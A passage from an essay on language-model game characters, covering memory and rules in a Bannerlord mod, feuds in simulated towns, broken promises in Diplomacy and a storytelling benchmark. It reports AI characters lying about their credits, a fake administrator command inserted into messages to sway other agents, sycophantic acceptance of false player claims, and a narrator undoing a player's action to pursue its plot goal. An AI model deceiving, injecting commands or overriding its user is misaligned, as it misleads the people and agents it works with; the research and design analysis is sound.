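The tutorials include an attempt to do without stored memory. To hold a meeting, the player can add a rule that makes one character's model write the lines of everyone present. The rule includes an instruction for each character to remember what they said, but this can't work by itself. When the player later meets one of the other guests alone, the software builds the prompt from that guest's file, which doesn't include the meeting. If somebody made a threat at the meeting, only the character whose model wrote the scene has a record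 of it.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

Players can write their own rules for the lords in a text file called actionrules.txt, which the mod adds to the prompt in every conversation. The tutorials recommend specific rules and give "NPC should be careful" as a bad example. In one good example, a lord with a strong sense of honour refuses to raid a friendly village, even on the player's orders, and explains why. Another good rule forbids characters from attacking settlements that belong to their own kingdom or its allies.

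These are only instructions to a model, so a persuasive player may get around them. Code could block every attack on one's own side by comparing the attacker's kingdom with the target's. If the mod already did this, players would hardly need to write a rule against such attacks, so the mod may not do it, or may not have done it in every case. The tutorials don't make this clear.

The mod's code decides which secrets a character knows. When the player first meets a character, the code draws a number from 0 to 100 for each secret in the mod's list. If the number is no higher than the secret's "knowledge chance", the character learns the secret and the code adds it to the prompt. A secret marked "high" access is supposed to require more trust, but the language model decides whether the player has earned that trust and whether the character reveals the secret.

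The settings also include a minimum romance level for marriage, 50 by default, and the mod manages the level itself as a number. Diplomatic actions are available only to rulers, and to vassals in certain situations. Either limit would be easy to enforce in code, and the mod may do so, but it could instead put the number 50 or the lord's rank into the prompt and rely on the model to respect it. A player could test the marriage limit by trying to persuade a lady to marry at romance level 30.

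The same character trait can act through a fixed game rule or through a language model's prompt. In version 1.5.7 of *Bannerlord*, a cruel commander gets 20% more loot from raids, and conversation can't change that figure. In an example rule for AI Influence, a cruel lord is "more likely to agree" to raid a village. How much more likely depends on the model, the rest of the prompt and what the player has just told him.

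### The ruler who declared war on his own faction

The tutorials include instructions for undoing a character's actions. Their example is Raganvad, a ruler who repeatedly declares war on his own faction.

No player asked for this betrayal, and it makes no sense as a story. The cause isn't documented, but the model may have confused two kingdoms' names in the prompt. The first declaration may then have gone into Raganvad's history and made the next one more likely, since models tend to continue patterns in their prompts. Whatever the cause, code that rejected declarations by a faction against itself would have prevented the betrayal.

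To repair this, the player needs a save from before the trouble began and must also edit Raganvad's file. With the game closed, the player finds the file for the affected campaign in the mod's folder, then deletes the offending parts of the conversation history, leaving his last acceptable reply in place. Two other fields in the file hold his latest response, and the player pastes the acceptable reply over both. The player then saves the file and loads the earlier save.

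Why both steps may be necessary is an inference from the way the mod stores its data. The wars belong to the world state, which is in the saved game. Raganvad's memories are in a separate file in the mod's folder, and that folder is named after the campaign rather than after a particular save. If the mod doesn't replace the file when the player loads an older save, the two records can disagree:

| What the player does | The war | Raganvad's memory |
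|---|---|---|
| Loads the older save only | Gone | Still contains the declarations, so he may repeat them |
| Edits the file only | Still under way | Clean |
| Does both | Gone | Clean |

Even after both steps, some outdated information may remain, because the repair doesn't change the campaign folder's files for rulers' public statements, alliances and current events. The file of statements keeps the last 15 from the past 50 days of game time. If other rulers' prompts draw on it, those rulers might still respond to a war that the older save has erased. The mod may well clear some of this information on loading, and MFive's update mentions a fix for systems that started incorrectly when a player loaded a save without leaving the game, but the tutorials don't confirm that the mod clears everything.

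The instructions also conflict with another page of the same tutorials, which describes the conversation history as automatic and not to be edited. A player with Raganvad's problem has little choice but to edit it anyway, which is a lot to ask of somebody who only wanted to play a war game. Later sections return to how a designer can make recovery part of the game.

### Other allies who can turn

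Voices of the Court does something similar for *Crusader Kings III*, a strategy game about medieval dynasties. According to its README, the mod lets players talk with the game's characters and affect the state of the game "to an extent". The README doesn't list the actions or describe how characters remember the player, which limits the comparison with AI Influence. *Crusader Kings III* suits this kind of mod because it already has opinions, rivalries and murder plots, so a mod would mainly need to connect conversation to them. It is unclear from the README whether a courtier can decide to join a plot because of something the player told him.

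Commercial developers have been more cautious. In *Where Winds Meet*, the treasure-hunter Fu Lubao can attack a player who insults him, but this isn't a betrayal because he was never the player's ally.

*Pharos Night* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a university project, a game about a tournament at a school of magic where the player competes against students run by a language model. Everyone explores a map, collects materials and turns them into magic cards for fighting. The player and the students can trade, exchange information and form temporary alliances. Each student remembers these dealings, and the memories affect its later behaviour. While a student wanders, the game prompts the model every five seconds to choose the student's next action.

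Either side can start a fight, but both must agree to a ceasefire. The fighters can talk between rounds, so a losing player can threaten, plead or surrender. Losers leave the tournament and only one student can win, so every alliance must eventually end.

Thirteen people tried the game and, on a scale of 1 to 5, gave the AI features 4.15 for being strategically meaningful and their own sense of control 3.41. Twelve found the characters livelier than traditional ones, but six complained that unpredictability sometimes reduced their control. The ratings cover making cards as well as the characters, and Hsu and colleagues don't report how often characters broke agreements, so the six may have been complaining about strange cards rather than betrayals. Still, a betrayal that a player couldn't have predicted feels much like a random event, which was Isla's worry about the aliens in *Halo 2*.

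### When betrayal pays

A little arithmetic from game theory shows when an ally gains by turning on the player. Suppose a lord earns c each season from trade with the player. He cares less about the future than the present, so he multiplies each season's gain by d, a number between 0 and 1, for every season he has to wait. If the alliance lasts for ever, it is worth:

c + cd + cd² + … = c / (1 − d)

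The lord could instead rob the player's caravan for a one-off gain of g, after which the trade ends for good. He does at least as well by staying loyal if:

c / (1 − d) ≥ g

Suppose c is 10 thousand denars and d is 0.8. Trade is then worth 10 to him this season, 8 next season and 6.4 the season after, and the whole series adds up to 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50. He should therefore rob a caravan worth 60 but not one worth 40.

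The threshold depends on what happens afterwards, and above all on whether the player remembers or the game keeps a record. In the table, c is always 10 and d is always 0.8.

| After the robbery | He stays loyal if the caravan is worth at most |
|---|---|
| The trade ends for good | 50 |
| The trade ends for good and reprisals cost him 5 in every later season | 70 |
| The trade stops, but resumes in the fourth season | 24.4 |
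| The trade resumes the next season as if nothing had happened | 10 |

The second figure is 70, the original 50 plus 5 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 20 for the reprisals. In the third case he loses only three seasons of trade, worth 10 + 8 + 6.4 = 24.4. So lasting reprisals protect even the caravan worth 60, which the loss of trade alone would not. A grudge that fades after three seasons leaves even the caravan worth 40 exposed.

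Whether the alliance would have lasted anyway matters just as much. If it has a 50% chance each season of ending for some other reason, d effectively falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the threshold drops to about 17. This is why the last few students in *Pharos Night* have little reason to keep their promises.

The same reasoning applies to a player who thinks about robbing a lord. In a game whose characters forget, betrayal has few consequences, and a player who notices this will probably betray characters often. Blood Feud makes the consequences of an execution worse than the loss of one friendship, because the player's relatives become targets and money can't ransom them.

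The model playing the lord doesn't do this calculation. A current model could easily do the arithmetic, but it writes the lord's next move from the text in front of it. The lord may betray the player because his persona describes him as ambitious, because the player insulted him, or because betrayal fits the story so far. The consequences can influence the model only if the prompt mentions them. For example, the prompt could include "You earn 10,000 denars a season from this alliance, and the last lord who broke one lost two castles." One of the example rules in the AI Influence tutorials does a little of this by having calculating lords consider the risks before they agree to a siege or an attack.

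Hard-coded consequences for betrayal are useful even if they don't affect the model's decisions. They weaken a lord who turned traitor for a silly reason, and they give the player compensation or at least revenge. The designer can also make the penalties for treachery harsher without rewriting any character's personality.

A player, unlike a lord, can undo a betrayal and its consequences by loading an earlier save. In AI Influence this may not work completely. If loading a save does leave the characters' files unchanged, a player could threaten an ally just to see what happens, reload, and find that the ally still remembers the threat, even though it never happened in the saved game.

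## Feuds among the characters themselves

Two characters can feud without a player's involvement. Suppose a rival smith called Osric steals 40 gold from Marta while every player is in another town. Game code moves the gold and adds the theft to Marta's memory. On Marta's next turn, the software puts that memory into her prompt, and the model may request an attack on Osric. If the attack goes ahead, the game code adds it to Osric's memory, and the model playing him may respond.

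A feud between characters needs the same parts as a grudge against the player, plus a clock that gives every character regular turns. In a game that runs the model only when somebody speaks to a character, Marta can't take revenge until a player speaks to her.

A little arithmetic shows why a feud may fizzle out in one town and consume another. If each hostile act provokes r further hostile acts on average, one punch leads to this many acts in total, counting the punch itself:

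1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If each violent act provokes an average of r more, a feud averages 2 acts in total when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the feud goes on until somebody dies, leaves or loses the means to fight. A model that is slightly more likely to retaliate can therefore produce a far more violent town. Witnesses can also add to a feud, because everyone who remembers a punch has a reason to respond.

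### Five towns of ten characters

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 places, where ten characters run by language models live together for 15 days. The researchers work for Emergence AI. The company's announcement, also titled *Emergence World*, presents the platform as a successor to games such as *Theme Park*, but the town has no player.

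The characters have more than 120 tools, which are functions like Marta's "sell item". They can talk, vote, write blogs and pay each other, and they can also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. The software restricts some tools to certain places, such as voting to the town hall and research to the library. Some joint activities need the other character's consent, but a character can punch anyone nearby.

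The software records events and conversations in each character's memory. Each character also labels the others, choosing from 20 types of relationship such as "rival" and "best friend". The next prompt lists these relationships under headings from "Close Bonds" to "Tensions", with a reason for each. According to the theft tool's description, the victim and anyone nearby will know who did it. A separate model also writes a daily newspaper that covers the town's conflicts.

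A character's energy falls constantly, and the character dies when it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. The prompt calls violence criminal and theft illegal, but it also suggests punching, intimidation, hugging and flirting as ways to gain "Influence".

Akkil and colleagues gave five towns the same ten personas, rules and tools, and changed only the model:

| Model | Alive at the end | Recorded crimes |
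|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, activity ended after seven days | 2 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | 237 |

The crime totals for the first four towns come from *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026). The mixed town's total comes from the researchers and may not be comparable, because it includes at least one act of intimidation, whereas their main count covers only punches, thefts and arson.

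*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) examined the published logs and concluded that the deaths in the table's Grok town came from lack of energy rather than from crime. Some characters ran out of energy while they still had credits to recharge. The Gemini town was about as violent, with roughly 46 crimes a day in both towns, but nobody there died.

The Claude town had no recorded crime, but its characters lied. The researchers confirmed 18 cases, more than in any other town, in which a character begged for credits and claimed to have none when the town's ledger showed otherwise. Its characters also cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, which might make them too agreeable for a designer who wants a lively village.

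### The first day in the Grok town

A published extract from the Grok town's log shows a feud forming on the first day. At 18:25 a character named Blackbox punched another character, Anchor, and said, "Pay for that." Anchor punched back in the same minute. About an hour later a third character, Flora, threatened Anchor and complained about tax evaders. At 19:38 Flora stole Anchor's credits. Anchor immediately called Flora a thief and demanded double the money back, threatening to tell the whole town of a bounty on Flora.

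By the end of that day, five of the ten characters had committed violations. According to Akkil and colleagues, similar chains of punches, threats and thefts continued until the town died out.

The extract doesn't show how the quarrel started, though Blackbox's words suggest an earlier offence and Anchor's reply began "Back for more?" Flora's theft may not be revenge, since Flora's persona includes using resources to "destabilize rivals". A designer reading this log would struggle to tell whether the three characters were feuding or just following their personas.

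### Kade's revenge

In the mixed town, one character broke rules that it had kept in the Claude town. Kade ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both, and in the Claude town committed no violations in 1,826 actions. In the mixed town Kade lived alongside Flora, who now ran on Gemini and kept setting fire to buildings. (The paper gives the number of fires as 28 in one place and 56 in another.)

On day 10, after Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from Flora twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions.

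Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that a character's behaviour depends partly on how those around it behave. The numbers alone are weak evidence for it, because at a rate of three violations in 4,122 actions (0.07%), about a quarter of runs of 1,826 actions would contain none. Kade's threat is better evidence because it listed the fires. Many players would think the revenge was fair, and a designer might be delighted with it.

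The researchers also report that Grok characters committed violations in 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town, compared with 4.6% in the town where everyone ran on Grok. They suggest that calmer neighbours restrained the Grok characters. But only three of the ten personas ran on Grok in the mixed town, and the quarrelsome Anchor wasn't one of them, so the difference could also come from the personas.

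### One published run per town

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times but published the figures for only one run of each. They report that the general outcome was the same each time while the numbers varied, and they don't say by how much. (Hyland-Wood and colleagues state that each model had only one run, which the original paper contradicts.)

Each town has only one published run, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between 683 crimes and 183 is chance. Akkil and colleagues decline to rank the models. They chose cheaper versions rather than each company's best, and none of the four is its company's newest model today. The safest conclusion is that, with the same personas, rules and tools, one town had no recorded crime and another had hundreds.

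### Refusing a crime or punishing it

Characters in the original town could report a crime, but the report had no effect. Hyland-Wood and colleagues at the company CoordX built their own version to find out what happens when a town enforces its rules. Emergence AI hadn't released its engine, so the team worked from the published prompts, personas and logs. They call the result "a re-implementation, not a replication".

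Their town has ten characters with the original personas, 39 tools, and runs of two or three game days. Every character runs on Grok, because the Grok town had been among the most violent, and the researchers used Grok 4.20 because the original version is no longer available. They registered four studies in advance and carried out 79 runs.

The three researchers have an interest in the outcome, since two of them designed the CoordX protocol that the studies test and all three designed its system of rules. To limit the effect of this, they published every run and the code. But the amount of crime in the later studies is partly a result of their choices, because they raised the rewards for crime until trial towns produced at least ten crimes a day.

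One persona, Anchor, also committed 90% of the crimes in the second study and 86% in the third. Its prompt, which comes from the original release, tells the character to "manufacture productive conflict" and includes "physical confrontations" among the methods.

In the strictest setting, code refused all 341 calls to the four crime tools over 18 runs, so no crime took place. As with the bank's payment check, this was bound to happen if the code worked. The characters' behaviour is more informative. Anchor kept trying, with 73 refused attempts in the first study alone. One of the strict towns still collapsed because its characters ran out of energy.

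The alternative is to let the crime happen and then punish the offender. In the second study, a victim or witness could report a crime at the police station. One version of the town proved a true report with a probability taken from Australian police statistics, such as 30% for a punch. Another looked up the crime in a signed record of every action and so could always prove it. The table gives totals for five runs of each version:

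| What the town did | Crimes | Crimes by characters other than Anchor | Crimes against those who had reported one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 191 | 39 | 0 |
| Punished, if witnesses could prove it | 267 | 18 | 28 |
| Punished, with proof from the record | 260 | 9 | 33 |
| Refused every crime | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Punishment didn't lower the total number of crimes, and offenders attacked the characters who had reported them. A town that relies on complaints to settle feuds can therefore start new ones. However, the other nine characters committed fewer crimes when the town punished them, but their prompts also stated how reliable the punishment was. That information may have had more effect than the punishment itself.

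Few victims had walked to the police station, so the third study let characters report a crime from anywhere. They then reported about one crime in three. Anchor received 54 of the 57 punishments. The median time from a punishment to the same character's next crime was one game hour, which is one turn.

However, the punishment was too mild to outweigh the gain from crime. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of Influence, and a proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected loss was 0.33 × 210, or about 69 points, which is less than the gain. Victims would have had to report more than 80/210, or 38%, of these acts before a character weighing gains against losses would stop.

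So the studies don't show that punishment never works on characters. Anchor probably wouldn't have done the calculation anyway. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that Anchor's reasoning treated a report as more conflict, which is what its prompt calls for.

### Allowing a limited number of crimes

Most games need something between these extremes, because a town where nobody can ever fight is dull and one that burns down before the player arrives is useless. In the closest setting, from the first study, the code capped how many crimes of each type the characters could commit.

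The researchers set the limits from Australian crime rates. They worked out how many crimes of each type ten people would suffer in three years, with one game day standing for a year, and multiplied the result by 1, 10, 30 or 100. Each setting had three runs:

| Limit | Average crimes per run | Range | Average refusals per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crimes allowed | 0 | 0 | 29.0 |
| Australian rate | 1.3 | 1–2 | 12.0 |
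| 10 times that rate | 7.0 | 6–9 | 11.0 |
| 30 times | 12.3 | 0–31 | 24.7 |
| 100 times | 5.3 | 1–13 | 0 |
| No limit | 12.3 | 0–33 | 0 |

No run exceeded its limits. With the limit set at 10 times the Australian rate, the three runs were fairly similar, which would help a designer who wants some trouble in every playthrough but not too much. At 100 times the rate, the characters never reached the limit, so it had no effect.

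A limit can stop widespread fighting but can't make characters quarrel, and one of the runs at 30 times the Australian rate had no crime at all. In another run at that level, the characters reached the limit on intimidation and moved on to punching. Separate limits can therefore push characters from a mild offence to a worse one. The whole town also shares each limit, so one aggressive character can use it up before anybody else has a reason to fight.

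### Victims who didn't strike back

The fourth study divided the characters among three organisations, one of which ran the town's server. When that organisation cheated, the server let Anchor commit 71 crimes, deleted them from the log and punished characters 55 times on false charges. The CoordX protocol prevented all of this by having the other organisations check every action.

A studio that runs its own game server has little need for this protection. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary central code also kept crime at zero when the server was honest.

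The victims' response is more relevant to feuds. Over five runs, the two honest organisations suffered 32 crimes as well as the 55 false punishments. Their characters attempted only 5 crimes against members of the cheating organisation, compared with 6 when the server was honest and no crime took place. They filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, though the server never upheld one. Nobody proposed expelling a member of the guilty organisation, although the rules allowed it.

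So the number of hostile replies per hostile act, r in the formula above, seems to have been close to zero for these characters. Most of the violence in the CoordX towns came from a single aggressor and wasn't really a feud. In the original Grok town, by contrast, Kade's persona committed violations in 3.6% of its actions, not far below the town's average of 4.6%, so the violence didn't depend on Anchor alone. The newer version of Grok or the rebuilt town may explain the difference.

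### Broken promises in *Diplomacy*

Characters can also wrong each other without committing a crime. In the board game *Diplomacy*, up to seven players fight for control of Europe as it was before the First World War. They negotiate freely, then all give their armies orders at the same time, and no rule forces anyone to keep a promise.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had language models play Diplomacy without special training. They tracked the promises of four models from 2025, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. The share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 51.2% (Kimi K2).

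Whether a promise was broken depended more on the type of promise than on the model. All four models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player's army or join an attack, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. A promise of neutrality is easy to keep, since France often needs only to leave another player alone.

These figures probably overstate deliberate treachery. A failure to act counted as a broken promise, and the models in the wider study gave illegal orders 6% to 14% of the time, so some betrayals may have been mistakes. The judgements are also rough, since copies of GPT-4o agreed only moderately with each other in a check on 50 messages. But a character whose ally never arrives can't easily tell whether the failure was deliberate, so a mistake can also start a feud.

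Hostility also grew without any particular offence. Players usually rated each other as neutral at the start, and by the end they had divided each other into friends and enemies. For nearly all models, a player fell steeply in the others' opinion as it gained territory. In a game about rival lords, a strong kingdom might therefore make enemies just by expanding.

One character can deceive another with the same tricks that players use. The researchers gave Turkey, whom every other character regarded as an enemy, a fake administrator command to insert into its messages. The fake command improved relations in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for ordinary lies. All the targets ran on one small model, Mistral Small, so characters run by stronger models may be harder to fool. A game that protects its characters only against text from players would still be open to this kind of attack.

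### Coalitions and an inherited quarrel

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simpler world, a grid on which 20 characters start out looking for food. They can give each other energy, steal it, have offspring and leave notes for others. All run on a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers ran each version of the world five times and used a Claude model to label the behaviour in the logs.

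Some characters formed coalitions openly, for example by greeting two others and offering to explore together, while others formed them by passing notes. On average, 41% of the characters in a group read a given note from that group, compared with 6% of outsiders. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the software used exchanges of notes to decide who belonged to which group. It also counted theft as a tie between two characters, so a group may contain enemies as well as allies.

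Stealing and other hostile acts were rare. One short feud began when the character being11 repeatedly took energy from being14, who took some back "in self-defense". Being11 then wrote a note recording the thefts on both sides and left for the north. Being14 sent it a warning, and the published messages show no further attack. Being11 could move away on the grid, but two shopkeepers on the same street wouldn't have that option.

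Notes can also keep a conflict alive after the original characters have died. At step 2603 of one run, a character left a note ordering everyone to report to a certain place. Characters later left notes calling for independence, and at step 2790 one left a new note again threatening anyone who disobeyed. No character lives for more than 100 steps, so everyone alive at step 2603 had died by then. A game with letters, notice boards or books could produce an inherited feud in the same way.

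But notes also seemed to help keep the peace. When characters couldn't read each other's notes, the labels for individual characters showed the most aggression and the least generosity of any version. Among groups, aggression was highest in a version with plentiful food, where some characters defended territory by draining the energy of anyone who entered. So characters can fight even when food isn't scarce. That version also gave them longer memories, which may have contributed, though longer memories alone didn't produce as much aggression.

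### Model, persona, tools and consequences

Language models don't always retaliate when they have the chance. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players put tokens into a shared pot and could pay to punish each other. The punishment a model received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next, between −0.13 and 0.12 for every size of model tested. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that the option to punish made four of nine models cooperate less, whereas it makes human groups cooperate more. These games are much simpler than a simulated town, and their punishments are deductions rather than burned houses, but the results are evidence against the idea that any model will start a feud by itself.

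Anchor's behavior depended on the model as well as the persona. All five of the original towns included Anchor, with the same instruction to create conflict. Anchor committed no crimes when run by Claude. When run by Gemini in the mixed town, Anchor committed three violations, while Flora and another Gemini character, Mira, committed 216 between them. In the third CoordX study, Anchor ran on Grok 4.20 and committed 233 of 272 crimes. An aggressive persona is therefore not enough without a model that acts on it, and a designer who changes the model may change how the character behaves.

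Small changes to the rest of the prompt can matter too. Duffy and colleagues rewrote their instructions to discourage armies from standing still, for example by telling the model that holding a position never wins. After the change, Mistral Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. The prompt in Emergence World also urges characters to act, and the description of its arson tool mentions "destruction, revenge, or chaos" as motives. Such wording may cause some of the crime, but neither town study tested a gentler version.

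The characters' tools limit how much damage a feud can do. Characters without a way to punch, steal or burn can still insult and lie to each other, but they can't destroy each other's houses. The rewards attached to the tools seem to matter less. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues switched off the effects of Influence, crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three.

The absence of consequences explains Anchor's behavior the least, since Anchor kept offending after dozens of punishments. It may explain more about the other characters, whose crimes fell from 39 to 18 or 9 when the town punished offenders.

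Neither group of researchers ran the town without Anchor's persona. That experiment would be easy to run, and if most of the crime disappeared, a designer with the same problem could solve much of it by rewriting one paragraph of a prompt.

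## Permitted actions that the designer did not want

A character can spoil a game without breaking its rules, even when nobody is trying to trick it. For example, the model may request an action that the game's code allows but that makes a quest impossible to finish. Games had this problem before they used language models.

### Radiant AI in *Oblivion*

The characters in Bethesda Softworks' 2006 role-playing game *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* ran on a system called Radiant AI. It gave them goals and some freedom in how to reach them, so a hungry character might steal food. The developers explain in a fan interview, GameBanshee's *Elder Scrolls IV*, that the system governed everything a character did, from choosing where to spend the night to crossing a room to pick something up. Each character had scores from 0 to 100 for traits such as aggression and responsibility, according to PC Gamer's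 *After hearing the king of funny Elder Scrolls clips explain how Oblivion*.

The best-documented fault involves a merchant who sold skooma, an illegal drug. The player was supposed to meet him during a quest for a guild of assassins, but in testing he was already dead when the player got there. Characters from a local drug den had run out of skooma and killed him for his supply. GamesBeat's 2010 essay *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* quotes this account by the designer Emil Pagliarulo. He wrote that Bethesda had to tone the characters down because they were occasionally "so goddamned smart and determined" that they ruined quests.

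The Escapist reports that programmer Steve Meister also confirmed the team had to stop some characters from attacking each other. More colourful stories about the tests are hard to trace to anyone who was there, and The Escapist recommends being sceptical of some of them.

The game allowed every step that led to the merchant's death. Addicts were meant to want skooma, characters could fight, and killing a man is one way to get his property. The game had no rule that this merchant had to be alive when the player arrived.

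Toning the characters down made them less surprising. The GamesBeat essayist played the finished game for more than 200 hours and could recall only one unusual event, a fight to the death between two archers in a forest. In the next game in the series, *Skyrim*, Bethesda cut the scales for aggression and responsibility to 0–3, and PC Gamer notes that its characters seem unable to commit unscripted crimes. Yet FRVR's *As The Elder Scrolls IV* quotes the designer Bruce Nesmith as saying that people notice Radiant AI in *Oblivion* because of its quirkiness.

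Bethesda could at least lower a number and know which code would use it. A studio can write "aggression: 5 out of 100" in the persona of Marta, the smith, but the effect depends on the language model and may change with a new version.

### A rule nobody wrote

Some missing rules concern a single action. Marta couldn't sell a sword for 80 gold, for example, but no rule stopped her from giving it away. Other missing rules concern how an action affects the rest of the story, and designers overlook these more easily because nothing looks wrong when the character acts.

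Suppose Marta stocks a silver key that the player will need in the final chapter. A travelling merchant offers the full price, and Marta sells it. The sale passes every check because Marta owns the key, the price is right and the merchant has the money. When the player comes for the key two weeks later, the merchant has left the map.

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, offer a useful way to write down what a story needs. They use three kinds of rule, which they call commitments:

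- An invariant must stay true during part of the story. In their version of the film *Iron Man*, the terrorists must not learn about the hero's armour until a certain point.
- An ordering rule puts one event before another. The terrorists have to capture the hero before he can build the armour in their workshop.
- An achievement is something that has to happen by the end, such as the player obtaining a piece of evidence.

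An achievement counts as broken as soon as it becomes impossible. Selling the silver key or killing the skooma merchant would break one. To catch this, the game has to check each action against what the story still requires as well as the current world state. This is easy for one key but much harder for a rumour that makes a whole town refuse to talk to the player.

### Can a model keep to a story?

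Ma and colleagues also tested how well models keep such commitments. They turned 100 film synopses into interactive stories. On average, a story has about 17 starting facts, 12 commitments and a sequence of 15 important plot steps. People reviewed every story and corrected the faulty ones.

The model under test plays the narrator, a role closer to a game master than to a single character. It receives the facts, the commitments and the current plot step, and describes what happens after each player action. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays a difficult player who might accuse somebody without evidence or try to skip to a later part of the film. This player has only the information their character has seen, and doesn't ask about prompts or hidden rules. Further copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash check each reply, and the run ends at the first conflict that a second check confirms, or after 100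 turns.

The table shows the results for six models. A run can end with more than one kind of conflict.

| Narrator | Average turns | Plot steps completed | Contradicted a fact | Broke a commitment | Mishandled the player's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
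| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% | 54% | 11% |

Even GPT-5.2 got through 20 turns without a conflict in only 42% of the films. Of all 600 runs, 3.5% reached turn 100.

Ma and colleagues describe four patterns of failure in these runs. The most common is contradicting an established fact. In the story based on *Alien*, the captain, Dallas, was on the bridge, but the narrator put him in a doorway without explaining how he got there and added, "He's not on the bridge."

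The narrator can also reveal information too early. In *Toy Story*, it mentioned Buzz Lightyear by name before the player's character, Woody, had heard of him.

In other runs, the narrator changed what the player had done. A player in *From Russia with Love* sent a message saying he was entering a hangar, and the narrator replied that the player had deleted the message without sending it.

The last pattern is blocking an action without a reason. A player in *Predator* tried to set a ship to destroy itself and activate the escape pod, but the narrator left the countdown waiting for confirmation and the pod dormant. A narrator may stop the player, but has to explain what stopped them.

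A run can be long without being good. GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns in *Iron Man* but reached only one of the 13 plot steps, so the player would have spent most of that time without advancing the plot. A human author who narrated the same film dealt with 19 difficult actions, reached all 13 steps and met every achievement. This result comes from one person and one film, but it shows that the task is possible.

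The scores are weak evidence about today's best models, because all six models tested are older. The checking seems fairly sound, because human experts disputed four of the 100 GPT-4o-mini results they reviewed, and two other models used as checkers found similar rates of contradicted facts.

The benchmark also tests only text, with no function calls or game engine. If a game stores Dallas's position, he can't be in two places at once, though a model can still describe him in the wrong place. Game code is therefore best at preventing the most common failure in the table. It helps much less with a secret that comes out too early or a reply that ignores what the player was trying to do.

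### A goal pursued by an unwanted route

The drug addicts in *Oblivion* reached their goal in a way their designers hadn't expected. A language model can do the same with a goal in its prompt.

The narrator's prompt in the benchmark makes advancing the current plot step the highest priority, above doing what the player asks. It also suggests acceptable ways to hold a player back, such as a physical obstacle or another character stepping in. Deleting the spy's message kept him out of the action too, but it undid a decision the player had already made.

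A companion told to "keep the player alive" could have the same problem. It might warn the player about an ambush, which the designer would like, but it might also lock the dungeon door and keep the key. The game will allow this if companions may lock doors and carry keys.

Designers can miss this kind of fault if they measure only what they set out to improve. Ma and colleagues added a memory system called HiAgent to GPT-4o-mini to help it keep track of the story. The share of runs with a broken commitment fell from 26% to 4%, but the share in which the narrator mishandled the player's action rose from 13% to 38%. The researchers suspect that HiAgent compressed the player's actions into summaries too vague for the narrator to answer properly.

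### Too much willingness to please

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, and a model keeps some of that tendency when it plays a character. Ma and colleagues argue that when a player's claim contradicts an established fact, models often accept the claim because agreeing seems more helpful.

The player doesn't have to be lying. Someone who has talked to several merchants may misremember and tell Marta, "You promised to keep the longsword for me." Marta made no such promise, but the model has her apologise, put the sword aside and refuse to sell it to the next customer. Similarly, if a player mutters, "I wish that guard would go away," a companion may act on the wish by attacking the guard, because companions are allowed to attack.

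Another experiment by Ma and colleagues gives some idea of how much pushy players contribute. They replaced the difficult player with a cooperative one who followed the story, and again used GPT-4o-mini as narrator:

| | Difficult player | Cooperative player |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 22.2 | 46.1 |
| Contradicted a fact | 60% | 56% |
| Broke a commitment | 26% | 9% |
| Mishandled the player's action | 13% | 18% |
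| Reached turn 100 | 3% | 19% |

The cooperative runs lasted about twice as long, so the percentages understate the improvement. Per 100 turns, contradicted facts fell from about 2.7 to 1.2 and broken commitments from about 1.2 to 0.2. Pressure from the player therefore seems to explain most of the broken commitments but only about half of the contradictions. None of the cooperative runs met all of its story's achievements, even though the player was trying to help.

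A merchant who never gives way is no fun to bargain with, so a designer can't simply make the character stubborn. It may help to tell the model what the character wants for herself. If Marta's prompt includes her rent and its due date, she has a reason to say no.

### Repetition that feeds on history

Raganvad, the ruler in AI Influence who kept declaring war on his own faction, was probably following a pattern set by his own past actions. Actions that are sensible when done once can also become patterns in this way.

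Suppose Marta gives a cheap knife to a beggar. The game adds the gift to her history, which goes into her next prompt. When another poor customer comes in, the prompt shows a smith who gives knives to the poor, so the model is more likely to have her give away another. After five gifts, the prompt shows hardly anything else. The rules allow each gift, but by evening Marta has no knives left to sell.

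A character's history works like a set of sample exchanges that nobody chose, showing the model how to behave. Developers also use this effect on purpose. Mian and colleagues found that 16 of the 42 systems they reviewed put sample exchanges in the prompt for this reason.

The narrator's prompt in the benchmark prohibits repetition by requiring every turn to add new information or change something. That suits a narrator but not a shopkeeper, who has to do much the same thing all day. For Marta, it would be better to summarize a run of similar events in one line that states their consequence, such as "You have given away five knives this week and can't afford another."

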